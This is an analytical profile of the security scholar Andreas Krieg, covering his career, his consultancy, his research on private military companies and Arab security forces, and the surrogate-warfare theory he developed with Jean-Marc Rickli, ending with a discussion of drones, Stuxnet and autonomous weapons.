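# Andreas Krieg: Career and Work of a Defence Scholar and Middle East Security Analyst

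## Training, academic posts and the consultancy MENA Analytica

Andreas Krieg is a scholar of war and security at King's College London who specialises in the Middle East, especially the Arab Gulf states. Journalists often quote him on Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and their neighbours. Readers interested in military technology are more likely to know *Surrogate Warfare* (2019), in which he and Jean-Marc Rickli argue that states pass the burdens of war to substitutes, which can be machines as well as militias or companies. Krieg also teaches military officers and has taught them in Britain and, for four years, in Qatar. He runs a political risk consultancy called MENA Analytica (MENA stands for Middle East and North Africa).

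### Education

King's College London's staff profile, *Dr Andreas Krieg*, describes his training only by theme. As a graduate student he worked on conflict studies and just war theory, the branch of ethics that deals with when a state may go to war and how its soldiers may fight. For his doctorate he moved to what King's calls "civil-security sector relations", the relations between a society, its government and the people who provide its security. He studied how these relations changed as companies took over more of the security work.

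Neither King's nor the author notes in Krieg's books give the university, year or title of his doctorate, and searches turn up no thesis catalogue entry or curriculum vitae. He held the degree by 2014, when the King's student newspaper, Roar News, called him "Dr Krieg" in *King's academics, Qatari military, and the £26m teaching deal*, an article on his teaching abroad. He may have earned it at King's, where the speakers' agency Champions Speakers says he was a consultant and research fellow from 2010, but this is a guess.

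His early publications fit the two themes. *Motivations for Humanitarian intervention* (Krieg, 2012), part of a Springer series on ethics, covers the normative debate in one part and the empirical record in another. *Towards a normative explanation* (Krieg, 2013) uses social contract theory, the idea that a state's authority rests on a bargain with its citizens, to explain why Western states rely on contractors. His 2016 book on contractors in humanitarian intervention combines the two subjects.

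A private military company is a firm that sells military services, from training and guarding to combat, and its staff are known as contractors. Critics often call such people mercenaries. Krieg (2018), in *Defining Remote Warfare*, a briefing for the research charity Oxford Research Group, rejected the label. A mercenary, in his account, fights abroad for individual gain and outside any contract or organisation. A contractor is the employee of a firm with a hierarchy and a local registration, which trades openly and seeks a profit for the business. Krieg also took over a well-known division of the industry by the political scientist P. W. Singer:

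- Provider firms sell combat and direct support for combat.
- Consultant firms sell training, advice and defensive security.
- Support firms sell logistics, intelligence gathering and technical help, and earn most of the industry's money.

Krieg distinguishes contractors from mercenaries by how they are organised, not by what they do, so a properly registered firm that sells combat still counts as a contractor. This distinction will do little to satisfy someone who objects to fighting for pay.

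Companies of this kind are non-state actors, a category that features in all his research. The term covers any armed or political group that is not a government, such as a militia, company or insurgency.

### King's and the British staff colleges

Krieg works in the School of Security Studies at King's. The school includes the Defence Studies Department, which teaches officers in partnership with the Defence Academy of the United Kingdom, the Ministry of Defence's centre for higher education. University-level teaching for serving officers at staff and defence colleges is usually called professional military education. It is often taught at master's level, and a biography in the Forum for Private Security Research's *Members* says a former lecturer in the department taught British and international officers at that level.

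King's has long taught military officers. Times Higher Education's *Officers come to King's* (1998) reported that the university had won a ten-year, £20 million contract to teach at the new Joint Services Command and Staff College. The Ministry of Defence was then merging the separate training of navy, army and air force officers. King's academics teach master's modules on the Advanced Command and Staff Course at the college, which is in Shrivenham, Oxfordshire. They also teach on the Global Strategy Programme at the Defence Academy's senior college, the Royal College of Defence Studies in London, according to King's College London's profile of another member of the department, *Dr Sarah Tzinieris*.

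In January 2022 King's secured the work again. The Defence Academy of the United Kingdom's *Leading institutions join forces to enhance academic provision* (2022) named the King's Institute for Applied Security Studies as the provider of teaching at both colleges and at the academy's Army Division. According to Joint Forces News (2022), the institute is part of the School of Security Studies and has the support of Cranfield University and the research organisation RAND Europe in the contract. King's College London's *New partnership with the Ministry of Defence to deliver defence and security education* (2022) mentions public servants and security professionals, from Britain and partner countries, as students alongside officers.

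Krieg joined the Shrivenham college in 2011, according to Champions Speakers. The date is plausible, but a booking agency is a weak source for a career, and no employer's record confirms the year. Krieg has also done research with Christopher Kinsey, who teaches at the college and has written on private military companies since the early 2000s. King's College London's *Professor Christopher Kinsey* lists two articles they wrote together, one from 2014 about commercial security in African states whose rulers govern through patronage, and one from 2021 about the force that fought the Islamist group Boko Haram.

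### Four years in Qatar

Qatar opened its own staff college, the Joaan Bin Jassim Joint Command and Staff College, in Doha in May 2013. Unipath's *Qatar military college expands offerings* (2015) described it as based on the college at Shrivenham and said that the Defence Studies Department, the British Ministry of Defence and the outsourcing company Serco delivered the postgraduate teaching. The first intake was 40 officers from Qatar's army, navy and air force, according to a company announcement on Defence IQ.

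King's describes the arrangement as a strategic contract between the State of Qatar, the Ministry of Defence and the university, but companies were also involved. A notice on Your POC shows that Serco's work included the college's learning resource centre and facilities management. NSC, a British simulation firm, won a three-year contract to develop and run wargames, exercises in which officers plan and fight an imaginary campaign. Al Defaiya's *NSC to Develop Wargame Exercises for Qatar Armed Forces* (2014) placed that work under the UK-Qatar Defence Co-operation Agreement. Krieg's teaching was therefore part of a larger British export backed by an agreement between the two governments.

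Roar News gave the fullest account of the teaching. It reported that in 2014 seven members of the department, including Krieg, were teaching strategy and leadership to Qatari majors and lieutenant colonels, the middle-ranking officers who usually attend staff colleges. The newspaper put the contract at £26 million over three years, but King's refused to disclose how much of that it was receiving. The article also noted that Qatar faced criticism for funding Hamas, which is why the contract made news on campus.

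Krieg went to Doha on secondment, keeping his university post while he worked there. King's says he stayed four years but doesn't give the dates. Roar News reported that he was in Doha in 2014, and the author note to his *Commercializing Cosmopolitan Security*, which Palgrave Macmillan published in September 2016, still listed him at the Qatari college. If he arrived no earlier than the opening in May 2013, he left in 2017 or 2018. The most likely dates are 2013 to 2017, because Champions Speakers lists him as starting new posts in both years, as "Directing Staff & Lecturer" (directing staff guide officers through a staff course) in 2013 and as associate professor in 2017. Four years is longer than the three-year contract that Roar News reported, so either the parties extended it or he stayed on under another arrangement.

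The agency adds that in 2015 he was conference director of DIMDEX, a maritime defence exhibition in Doha. No other source confirms this.

Rickli held a post at the same college. Gulf Research Meeting's *Dr. Jean-Marc Rickli* lists him as an assistant professor in the Defence Studies Department who worked in Doha, so he and Krieg had both worked on the same teaching contract before they wrote *Surrogate Warfare*. Krieg's posting in Qatar is also relevant to his later commentary on Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which were on opposite sides of the Gulf crisis that began in 2017. The posting gave him close knowledge of Qatar's military, but it is not evidence that anyone in Doha influenced what he wrote.

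The college's later history is less certain. In December 2025, Qatar University signed a memorandum of understanding with the Joaan Bin Jassim Academy for Defence Studies, which Al Defaiya's *Qatar University, Joaan Bin Jassim Academy for Defense Studies Sign MoU* (2025) describes as a leading institution in Qatar. The shared name suggests that the academy grew out of the staff college or absorbed it.

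### The Royal College and the question of his title

After Qatar, Krieg went on a second secondment, to the Royal College of Defence Studies. The Middle East Institute's undated contributor's note, *Andreas Krieg*, describes him as an assistant professor there. A note on Amwaj.media, a news site on the region, is also undated and describes him as an associate professor there. His most recent article for the Middle East Institute appeared in July 2019, so 2019 is a reasonable guess for the date of the institute's note. His King's profile still lists the Royal College alongside the School of Security Studies, and no source gives an end date for the secondment.

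His duties there are also unclear. Champions Speakers mentions his teaching of senior military and diplomatic officials. King's College London's *Dr Benjamin Kienzle* records that Kienzle, a colleague on a similar secondment to the Royal College from 2020 to 2025, directed academic studies, advised the commandant and ran a King's master's degree. Krieg may have had a smaller role.

Sources variously call Krieg an assistant professor, an associate professor and a senior lecturer. The four main British academic grades are traditionally lecturer, senior lecturer, reader and professor, but many British academics also use the American titles, especially with foreign readers. A lecturer is roughly an assistant professor, and a senior lecturer is roughly an associate professor. "Senior lecturer", the title King's gives Krieg, and "associate professor", the title his American publisher uses, therefore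 refer to the same job.

Krieg was promoted once, from assistant to associate professor, but the date is uncertain. He was an assistant professor in September 2016 and an associate professor by May 2023, when Georgetown University Press published his *Subversion*. Champions Speakers dates the change to 2017. That is hard to reconcile with the Middle East Institute's note, which lists him as an assistant professor after his return from Qatar, although such notes are often out of date. King's own profile, for example, includes news about Donald Trump's second term, so it was online in 2025 or later, but it still describes Krieg as having "just completed" the book on surrogate warfare, in wording that also appears in his 2018 briefing. The title at the top of the profile, senior lecturer, is probably current, because the South China Morning Post's *Andreas Krieg* also uses it.

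King's also lists him as a fellow of its Institute of Middle Eastern Studies, and the Global Institute's *Dr. Andreas Krieg* lists him as a senior research fellow there.

### MENA Analytica

The founding date of Krieg's consultancy is clearer than any date in his academic career. *Company Overview for MENA ANALYTICA LTD (12188573)*, from the British register Companies House, lists the firm as a private limited company incorporated on 4 September 2019 and active in April 2024. Krieg became a director on the day of incorporation and was the only officer in May 2024, with no resignations before then, according to Companies House's *People for MENA ANALYTICA LTD (12188573)*. The speakers' agency also correctly dates his directorship to 2019.

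The register lists MENA Analytica's activity as "news agency activities", but this is weak evidence about its business because companies choose their own codes from a standard list. Georgetown University Press instead calls it a political risk firm and Krieg a geostrategic consultant there. Political risk consultants advise clients on how events such as wars, sanctions and changes of government could affect their interests.

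The main source on the firm's services is Champions Speakers, an agency with a commercial reason to make Krieg sound impressive. It says the firm forecasts geopolitical risks and writes risk assessments and strategic recommendations to order. It names government agencies, law firms, financial institutions and insurance companies as clients of his consultancy work, and says he has a team of regional experts. The register lists a company's officers but not its employees or freelancers, so it doesn't show whether a firm with one director also has a team of analysts.

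Krieg may have been doing this kind of work before he set up the company. The Middle East Institute's note describes him as a political risk analyst for governmental and commercial clients in the Middle East, but does not mention MENA Analytica. None of these sources names a client, so readers cannot check whether his paid advice has involved the governments he writes about. The King's profile, where many readers would look first, does not mention the firm.

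## Research on private military companies and Arab security forces

Before he wrote about surrogate warfare, Krieg studied whether Western states should hire private military companies to rescue foreigners, and why Arab governments lost control of their countries after 2011. In both areas, he asked whom a security force protects and what it gets in return.

*Commercializing Cosmopolitan Security* (2016) deals with private military companies. The French defence ministry's library catalogue describes Krieg's book as a reworked doctoral thesis in war studies from King's. It dates the thesis to 2015, although he seems to have held the doctorate by 2014.

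### The case for sending contractors

The responsibility to protect is the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. United Nations members endorsed it in 2005 and left any use of force to the Security Council. Governments have seldom wanted to send ground troops for the purpose, and Krieg asks whether the private contractor would do the job better. "Cosmopolitan" in his title refers to security owed to all people, whatever their citizenship. His argument runs roughly as follows:

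1. A state owes protection first to its own citizens. This is its side of the bargain in social contract theory.
2. Soldiers are part of the bargain. Krieg (2016), in *The Nature of Civil–Military & Civil–Contractor Relations*, treats the ties between society, state and soldier as covenants, that is, as binding promises and not just paid exchanges. Soldiers risk their lives for their fellow citizens.
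3. Liberal states can no longer ignore distant wars. Krieg (2016), in *Introduction*, puts this down to globalisation, which carries the effects of a conflict far beyond its borders. But rescuing strangers goes beyond what the soldier promised to do.
4. Governments therefore keep their soldiers out of danger. Krieg's cases include the United States in northern Iraq and the Balkans, and Germany in Afghanistan, where the government kept its contingent small and so understated its commitment. He uses Somalia and Bosnia to show commanders limiting the risks their troops ran.
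5. Contractors stand outside the bargain. They have a contract with a company, and Krieg calls society's relations with them "apathetic". A government can expose them to more danger without breaking a promise to its own people.

The claim about more ethical outcomes depends on how a war is fought. When planners protect soldiers by replacing them with aircraft and other technology, the risk can shift to civilians. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without invading, while Serbian forces drove hundreds of thousands of Albanians out of Kosovo. Ground troops might have stopped some of the expulsions. If contractors would go where governments won't send soldiers, they could protect more people and perhaps kill fewer by mistake.

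The public often pays less attention to dead contractors than to dead soldiers, but it is not always "apathetic". In March 2004 a crowd in Fallujah displayed the bodies of four American contractors, and within days US Marines attacked the city. A government that sent several thousand contractors into a civil war could not count on indifference at home.

King's entered the book in the Research Excellence Framework 2021, the national assessment of university research, and asked the assessors to count it double. To support this request, the university said that Krieg had spent three years on the research and interviewed contractors and mercenaries who had never spoken to an academic before, but it did not say how many. It also credited him with showing for the first time how private military companies carry out combat operations. That gives him too much credit, because Eeben Barlow, the former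 head of the South African company Executive Outcomes, had published his own account of the company's wars in 2010.

Such interviews are good evidence of how contractors work and see themselves, but weaker evidence of what a company would do in a humanitarian intervention, because no Western government has hired one to fight in that kind of war. Contractors also have an obvious interest in presenting themselves as trustworthy enough for the job.

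### Accountability, profit and consent

Critics of the industry worry most about accountability. Soldiers who commit crimes face military law, but it can be unclear whose law applies to a contractor who comes from one country, works for a company in a second and fights in a third. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tried to clarify the legal position with the Montreux Document of 2008, which created no new law or court. The ICRC's *Speaking law to business* explains that the document covers states' legal obligations and good practice when private military companies operate in armed conflicts.

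In *The PMC's Corporate Decision-Making in Humanitarian Intervention*, Krieg (2016) identifies three relationships that a private military company must manage: with the client state, with its stakeholders and with its contractors. These relationships shape the company's planning and, through it, how contractors behave in the field. He also thinks a company can reproduce a moral version of the principal–agent relationship, in which one party acts on another's behalf. This gives the client some leverage, since it can refuse to pay or rehire the company. That leverage is commercial, however, and does not make the company legally accountable. The three relationships also do not include the people the contractors protect.

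Krieg responds to concerns about the profit motive by appealing to contractors' professional identity and their role towards the client state and the public. Many contractors are former soldiers, and people can work conscientiously for a salary, as soldiers do. The concern is stronger when applied to the firm, which may earn more if a mission lasts longer or if it hires cheaper staff, and employees' professional pride does little to prevent this.

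The objection about public consent is harder to answer. The political scientist Elke Krahmann also starts from the social contract, but she uses it to compare how outsourcing in Britain, the United States and Germany has affected democratic control over armed force. Krieg sees it as an advantage that contractors are outside the social contract, because sending them breaks no promise to society. But including soldiers in the contract protects them from misuse and also gives voters a reason to watch what their government does with them. Krieg's proposal addresses the misuse of soldiers but gives voters less reason to pay attention, and a government that can intervene without much public attention can do so for bad reasons as easily as for good ones.

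### The 2018 report on the industry

Krieg returned to the subject in a March 2018 briefing for the Oxford Research Group's Remote Warfare Programme. The programme used "remote warfare" to mean countering threats at a distance without deploying large forces of one's own. Krieg argues that states everywhere have come to depend on contractors, though Western states hire them mostly for support and others also hire them for combat. He cites estimates that the industry's annual turnover grew from $55 billion in the late 1990s to $220 billion in 2014.

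Krieg's evidence on Western forces is mainly American. At the peak of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US Defense Department had 202,100 contractors in the region. About 54,000 of them, more than a quarter, provided armed services, although Krieg also writes that only "a small percentage" of contractors with Western forces carry arms. In 2015, three quarters of the contractors working for the American command in the region did logistics. He concludes that middle powers such as Britain and France could no longer mount military expeditions without commercial suppliers.

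Troop caps show most clearly what governments gain from using contractors. These caps are legal or political limits on how many soldiers may deploy to a country, and contractors don't count towards them. In Afghanistan the United States kept to a ceiling of 9,800 troops while contractors made up 72 per cent of the Defense Department's personnel there, which implies roughly 25,000 contractors. Krieg argues that the market lets Western states hide the real costs of war.

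He also doubts assurances that contractors stay out of the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a strike. In the United States, contractors launched and landed drones and analysed the intelligence that pilots used when deciding whether to fire.

Outside the West he finds companies doing the fighting:

- **United Arab Emirates:** Erik Prince, the founder of Blackwater, set up a company in Abu Dhabi in 2010, at first to guard infrastructure. It became the basis for a brigade of 1,800 South Americans. By October 2015 several hundred contractors, mostly Colombians, had reportedly arrived in Yemen.
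- **Russia:** The Wagner Group fought in Ukraine and Syria and gave Moscow some deniability. Russia's defence ministry admitted in 2017 to 41 military deaths in Syria, but at least 73 contractors had also died there.
- **Nigeria:** In 2015 the government hired Barlow's later company, STTEP, against Boko Haram. Its contractors flew helicopter gunships and fought alongside local troops. Krieg credits the six-month campaign with driving the group out of much of Borno State. Barlow blamed American pressure for the early end of the contract.

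Nigeria is the closest case here to the intervention Krieg imagined in 2016, because a small professional force took ground from a group that was killing civilians. But the client was Nigeria's own government, so the case provides little evidence about whether a foreign state would pay for such a rescue. Krieg also relies partly on Barlow, who had strong reasons to praise the operation.

Krieg attributes the difference between Western and other states to a norm against mercenaries that he thinks applies only in the West. This is the weakest part of the briefing. African governments led much of the campaign against mercenaries after independence, and the Organisation of African Unity adopted a convention against them in 1977. Need and money explain his cases better. The Emirates had few citizens to recruit and plenty of money, and Nigeria's army had no experience of counterinsurgency. Krieg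 also dates the work of Executive Outcomes in Angola and Sierra Leone to 1995 and 1999, but it began in 1993 and 1995, and the company had closed by the start of 1999.

Krieg is noticeably cooler towards contractors in 2018 than in his 2016 book, where he recommended them for a particular purpose. He describes an industry that has made itself hard to do without, and his humanitarian proposal plays no part in the argument. He cites an American commission's finding that waste, fraud and abuse in wartime contracts may have cost taxpayers up to $60 billion, and describes firms that overcharged while passing the work to unqualified subcontractors. He recalls that an American company trained the Croatian army before its 1995 offensive against the Serbs, which led to accusations of war crimes. He also concedes that contractors can still evade regulation by their home state, the host state and the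 state that hires them, which weakens his earlier answer on accountability.

He had not turned against the industry, though. He still rejects the mercenary label, calls the trend irreversible and expects contractors to make armed forces more effective if states keep enough control. Some of the change in tone comes from the type of work, since the briefing was a commissioned survey and the book a moral argument. But his view of public indifference did change. He argues in the book that it frees a government to save strangers, and in the briefing that it helps governments conceal their wars.

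### Arab regimes and their security forces

Krieg's work on companies had already led him to study states where the social contract barely exists. *The Role of Commercially Provided Security in Africa's Patrimonial Security Complex*, by Krieg and Kinsey, describes African security sectors split into factions that protect only the groups tied to a ruling elite. A private company there becomes one more faction. In the 2018 briefing, Krieg gives the examples of many Lebanese security firms that worked only for clients of their owner's sect, and of senior Nigerian naval officers who spent money meant for boats on security companies they owned. He heard about the Nigerian officers from a commander of navy special forces he interviewed at Shrivenham in May 2017, so his links with the staff college also helped his research.

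In *Socio-Political Order and Security in the Arab World* (2017), Krieg rejects the assumption that liberal values and democracy would cure the region's problems. He attributes its instability to people's unmet need for security as individuals. He argues that a regime can last only if it provides that security inclusively, and that armed groups outside the state may take over the role if it fails.

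Krieg describes the old order as a system of patrons and protégés, in which a ruler gives jobs, money and protection to chosen groups and expects loyalty in return. Security forces are part of this system. In the 2018 briefing, he writes that rulers keep these forces loyal through favouritism, coercion and the way they structure them. Officers who owe their careers to a ruling family have good reason to defend it against the public. Krieg wants the change described in the book's subtitle, *From Regime Security to Public Security*.

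In Krieg's view, the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, exposed the weakness of this arrangement. The behaviour of the armies partly supports this view. In Tunisia and Egypt, the generals let their presidents fall and kept their institutions intact. In Libya and Yemen, the forces split, often by family, tribe or region. Most of Syria's senior officers stayed loyal to the president, and the country went to war. King's College London describes Krieg's wider interest as the competition between states and violent non-state actors to provide "communal resilience", roughly a community's ability to protect and sustain itself.

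A separate chapter covers the privatisation of security in Iraq and the rise of the Islamic State group (ISIS). Privatisation here means that people turn to armed men from their own community for safety because the state's forces serve somebody else. Iraq's recent history fits this description quite well. American officials disbanded the Iraqi army in 2003. Nuri al-Maliki, prime minister from 2006, put loyalists in command and brought elite units under his own office. His government gave Sunni tribal fighters, who had helped the Americans against al-Qaeda, far fewer permanent posts than it had promised. In April 2013 security forces killed dozens of people at a Sunni protest camp in Hawija. When ISIS attacked Mosul in June 2014, a much larger government force collapsed, and many Sunni residents saw little reason to defend it. Shia volunteers then joined militias to protect Baghdad and the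 south. By that summer, Iraqis' protection depended heavily on their sect and where they lived.

The theory explains the collapse of the army better than the success of ISIS. ISIS had grown strong in the Syrian war and ruled by terror, so its control of Mosul doesn't show that residents preferred it to provide security. "Individual security" is also a broad idea. If it includes income and dignity as well as physical safety, almost any grievance will confirm the argument.

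Independent academic reviews of Krieg's book are hard to find. On the publisher's page, Ibrahim Fraihat, formerly of the Brookings Institution's centre in Doha, praises it for proposing new ways of defining security in the Arab world. The publisher chose this endorsement to sell the book, and it doesn't test the claim about which regimes last.

The evidence from Syria is mixed. Bashar al-Assad offered most Syrians no security, yet he stayed in power for more than thirteen years after the uprising began because Iran, Russia and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah fought for him. In late 2024, when his allies were weak or busy elsewhere, his own soldiers largely stopped fighting and he fell in less than two weeks.

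## Surrogate Warfare, written with Jean-Marc Rickli

In *Surrogate Warfare*, a patron hands over some of the burden of war to a surrogate, as Iran did when it relied on Hezbollah to defend Assad. Most writers would call Hezbollah a proxy, the older word for a state or group that fights on behalf of an outside power. Krieg and Jean-Marc Rickli prefer "surrogate" because it also covers hired companies, armed drones and computer worms. The main question about their theory is whether one word can usefully cover so much.

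### How the book came about

Rickli works at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss foundation that trains diplomats, officials and officers. His 2021 biography there lists him as head of global and emerging risks, a research fellow at King's and a United Nations expert on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. His UN role was with the Group of Governmental Experts, where states discuss how to regulate such weapons. He and Krieg had both taught on the Doha contract and probably met through it, though neither seems to have explained in print how they came to write together.

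Krieg had published most of the theory before he named Rickli as his co-author. *Externalizing the burden of war*, his 2016 article in International Affairs, applied it to Barack Obama's policy in the Middle East. That December, he announced the book with Rickli in a blog post, *Surrogate War and the Illusion of State-Centrism*. Their joint article in Defence Studies followed in 2018, and Georgetown University Press published the book in June 2019. By then, the planned subtitle had changed from "A Mode of War for the 21st Century" to "The Transformation of War in the Twenty-First Century".

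The publisher's 2019 flyer for *Surrogate Warfare* still lists Krieg as an assistant professor. So does GCSP's *The transformation of warfare in the 21st century* (2019), a notice of a public discussion with Krieg and Rickli that September. His promotion therefore probably came after 2017.

### The definition and the motives

Krieg defines surrogate warfare as a patron shifting some or all of the burden of war to a human or technological substitute, mainly to spare its taxpayers, policymakers and armed forces. The burden can be strategic (directing the war), operational (running a campaign) or tactical (fighting a battle). In his account, a proxy replaces the patron's whole military effort and follows the patron's orders, whereas a surrogate may replace only the infantry while the patron supplies aircraft or intelligence. Either party can be a state or a non-state actor, and their cooperation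 can be coincidental.

The use of surrogates in war is ancient. Krieg and Rickli begin *Surrogate Warfare* with the Canaanite mercenaries who rescued Pharaoh Ramses II at Kadesh, then discuss Francis Drake, who captured a Spanish treasure ship off South America in 1579 under a royal licence. Drake brought Elizabeth I plunder worth half the Crown's ordinary yearly revenue, and she could deny responsibility for him. Krieg's 2016 article gives several Roman examples, including Arminius, a German chieftain who supplied Rome with tribal support east of the Rhine but turned on the Romans in AD 9 and destroyed three legions.

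Krieg gives four motives for using surrogates:

- Cost: The patron weighs the urgency of a crisis against the money, lives and political support that intervention might cost. Krieg considers this the most important motive for the United States.
- Capability: The patron may lack suitable troops. A state that has cut its army and invested in technology will also be readier to send machines.
- Deniability: In Libya in 2011, Qatar armed and trained rebels, possibly in breach of a Security Council resolution. The United States tacitly approved but did not want to be seen doing the same.
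- Local legitimacy: Local fighters know the society they fight in and provoke less hostility than foreign soldiers would.

Krieg cites figures of 6,000 Americans killed and more than $1.5 trillion spent in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, but he does not blame the American public for Obama's reluctance to send troops. He points to polls from 2014 and 2015 that showed growing support for ground forces against ISIS, and he treats fear of casualties as mostly a belief among politicians about what voters will tolerate. In the blog post, however, he describes casualty aversion as a real and mainly Western phenomenon that puts pressure on leaders. If politicians have instead misjudged the public, they could send soldiers more often than the theory implies.

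### Clausewitz's trinity

Krieg and Rickli read the "trinity" in *On War* (1832), by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, as a relationship between society, state and soldier. The state decides on war, and citizens serve as soldiers to protect the society they come from. War therefore burdens all three. As John Williams explains in his 2020 review of *Surrogate Warfare* in *Ethics & International Affairs*, a surrogate moves many of the worst burdens outside this relationship. Krieg had already used this idea of a bargain between soldier and society to argue for sending contractors on humanitarian missions.

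Krieg and Rickli call war outside the old triangle "neotrinitarian". They think four changes have produced it, which Krieg sets out in the blog post:

- Conflicts are globalised, so that people far away feel their effects and no single authority can contain them.
- They are privatised, because armed groups and companies compete with states for authority.
- They are "securitised". Leaders no longer face one obvious enemy, so they act against risks that are partly a matter of perception.
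- They are "mediatised", which means that cameras record every mistake and an audience at home sees it.

A government under these conditions feels that it must act but has trouble justifying its soldiers' deaths. Surrogates let it act while putting fewer of its own soldiers at risk.

This is a good account of Western interventions after 2001, but it rests on a loose reading of Clausewitz. His trinity consisted of passion, chance and reason, which he associated mainly with the people, the army and the government. A militia war has plenty of all three, even though the nation state's arrangement with its citizen soldiers has weakened. Krieg himself describes the nation state as a "historical anomaly". *Remote Warfare*, E-International Relations' introduction to the wider debate about war at a distance, distinguishes more carefully between the nature of war and its character, the way people fight,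 and argues that only the character has changed.

### Substitution and control

A patron that hands the burden of war to a surrogate also gives up some control. Williams describes how patrons limit this loss. They can place special forces with the surrogate's units, train and equip it from a distance, or pay it. In the loosest arrangement, the patron only benefits from what another group was doing anyway.

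Krieg rejects the view of Andrew Mumford, a scholar of proxy war, that fighting through surrogates is a low-risk way to intervene. Surrogates have their own agendas, as the United States learned from the mujahideen it had armed in Afghanistan. They may also coordinate badly with the patron, which delayed the rebels' victory in Libya. Commanders can divert weapons and money. Krieg writes that American aid to the Syrian opposition went into building patronage, and that rulers in Egypt and Yemen used military aid to pay off important officers. A failing surrogate may also pull the patron into a war that the patron wanted to avoid.

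His conclusion that Obama's policy had "fatally damaged" America's claim to be a superpower was too strong. Gulf rulers doubted American protection, but they had few alternatives and went on hosting American bases.

### The war on ISIS

Krieg uses the campaign against ISIS as his main example in the 2016 post. Almost every government involved wanted ISIS beaten, but each also used the campaign to prepare for what would come afterwards.

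| Patron | Surrogates | Aim, according to Krieg |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Militias in Iraq and Syria, above all Hezbollah | Keep its position in Baghdad, Damascus and southern Lebanon |
| Russia | Former special forces working as contractors, under Russian air cover | Keep Syria as its last forward base in the region |
| Turkey | Manned and unmanned aircraft, the Free Syrian Army, Sunni tribesmen in Iraq | Keep jihadists and Kurdish forces away from its border |
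| Saudi Arabia and Qatar | The Free Syrian Army and more extreme Islamist groups | Use Islamism against Arab nationalist rule |
| United States | First the Free Syrian Army, later the Syrian Democratic Forces and Kurdish units; in Iraq, the Kurdish peshmerga | Contain the conflict without a costly commitment |

France, Germany and Britain also backed the peshmerga. Krieg treats the Gulf states as surrogates as well as patrons, because they dealt with Islamist rebels in northern Syria on Washington's behalf. He calls the result a "massive clash of surrogates", in which the United States supported Kurdish fighters whom Turkey, its NATO ally, was bombing.

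Krieg thought surrogates had so far kept their patrons from fighting one another directly, and later events mostly support this view. In February 2018 American forces killed a large number of Russian contractors near Deir ez-Zor. Moscow had never acknowledged them as its troops and did not retaliate. A year later the Syrian Democratic Forces, with American air support, took the last territory ISIS held in Syria. Few Americans died in the campaign, but local people suffered heavily. *Remote Warfare* reports that the bombardment destroyed 80 per cent of the city of Raqqa.

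He also predicted that the future of Syria and Iraq would depend on non-state actors and their ability to govern. This was a good forecast for Syria, where Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the advance on Damascus in 2024, had spent years running Idlib province.

The example is weakest in Iraq in 2014 and 2015, where American aircraft bombed ISIS while Shia militias with Iranian advisers fought it on the ground. Krieg counts the Iranians as surrogates of the United States, but American officials denied any joint operations, and Washington had neither recruited nor armed these militias. Krieg and Rickli set a stricter test in their later book, where they write of "authorizing a substitute" and say that a surrogate is more than the enemy's enemy. By that test, Iran was a rival fighting the same enemy, not an American surrogate.

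### Iran as a patron

The book's longest case study, a full chapter, covers Iran. Williams considers it one of the most important parts of the work. Krieg and Rickli present Iran as the state that has done most to put surrogates at the centre of its grand strategy, whereas other states add them to particular missions. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, especially its branch for operations abroad, the Quds Force, created some groups and trained and equipped others. Iran uses these groups at every level, from fighting local battles to deterring other states.

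Krieg and Rickli call this the "externalization of strategic defense" in the chapter's title. Iran moves its front lines into other countries and keeps its enemies busy there, so they are less able to threaten the revolution at home.

The strategy worked for a long time and then failed quickly. Hamas, which Iran had funded and armed, attacked Israel in October 2023, and American intelligence reportedly found that the timing surprised Iranian leaders. Israel badly weakened Hezbollah the following year, and Assad fell that December. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran directly, and the United States joined in. Krieg and Rickli's argument about control helps explain the failure, since keeping its front lines abroad made Iran depend on the choices and strength of the people who held them.

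### Machines as surrogates

Krieg treated aircraft as surrogates from the start. In his 2016 article, he wrote that air strikes take soldiers partly out of danger and drones take them out entirely. Krieg also wrote that machines filled gaps where human surrogates were "absent or deemed unreliable". The best reason for studying human and machine surrogates together is that one can replace the other. A president who wants to attack a group in Yemen without sending infantry can either arm its local enemies or fly drones.

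Krieg and Rickli extend the idea beyond aircraft with Stuxnet, a computer worm, probably created by the United States and Israel, that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In their account, the worm arrived on a USB drive, infected the industrial controllers and changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, without the operators noticing. By late spring 2010 Iran had to replace more than a tenth of them. An air raid might have done more damage, but it would have been far more expensive and politically harmful, and impossible to deny.

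Stuxnet also illustrates the problem of control, because nobody steered it once it was inside the plant. The worm later spread to computers in many other countries, which is how security researchers found it.

Militias disobey their patrons because they have different aims. A patron can control a piloted drone, which has no aims of its own, better than any ally. Autonomy brings back the trade-off between substitution and control, because the machine then makes choices that nobody reviews. Williams writes that Krieg and Rickli treat today's drones as a starting point. They expect autonomy to grow in surveillance and intelligence work and possibly in strikes, and they expect cyber operations to join with other systems in an "assemblage" of technological surrogates. Such systems could act too fast for meaningful human supervision. Much of the technology also comes from private companies, so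 governments have less influence over it through arms control treaties and defence research budgets than they had over earlier weapons.

Krieg put his own view more starkly in an interview with Polytechnique Insights, *Is there anything new about ‘surrogate’ warfare?*, probably from 2021. He said that earlier technology assisted human judgement, but artificial intelligence replaces it and lets people remove themselves from the decision. He argued that a patron always keeps some control over a human surrogate, but that with AI "the human is no longer able to control it". He wondered whether people would have to build machines to control the machines. He also said that the United States had once insisted on a human "in the loop", a person who approves each attack, but that Chinese research was pushing it to reconsider.

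Both claims need qualifying. A 2012 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is a looser standard than human approval of every strike. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon still chooses the place, the time and usually the type of target, but loses the chance to stop a particular attack. That loss is serious, but it leaves more human control than Krieg's statement implies.

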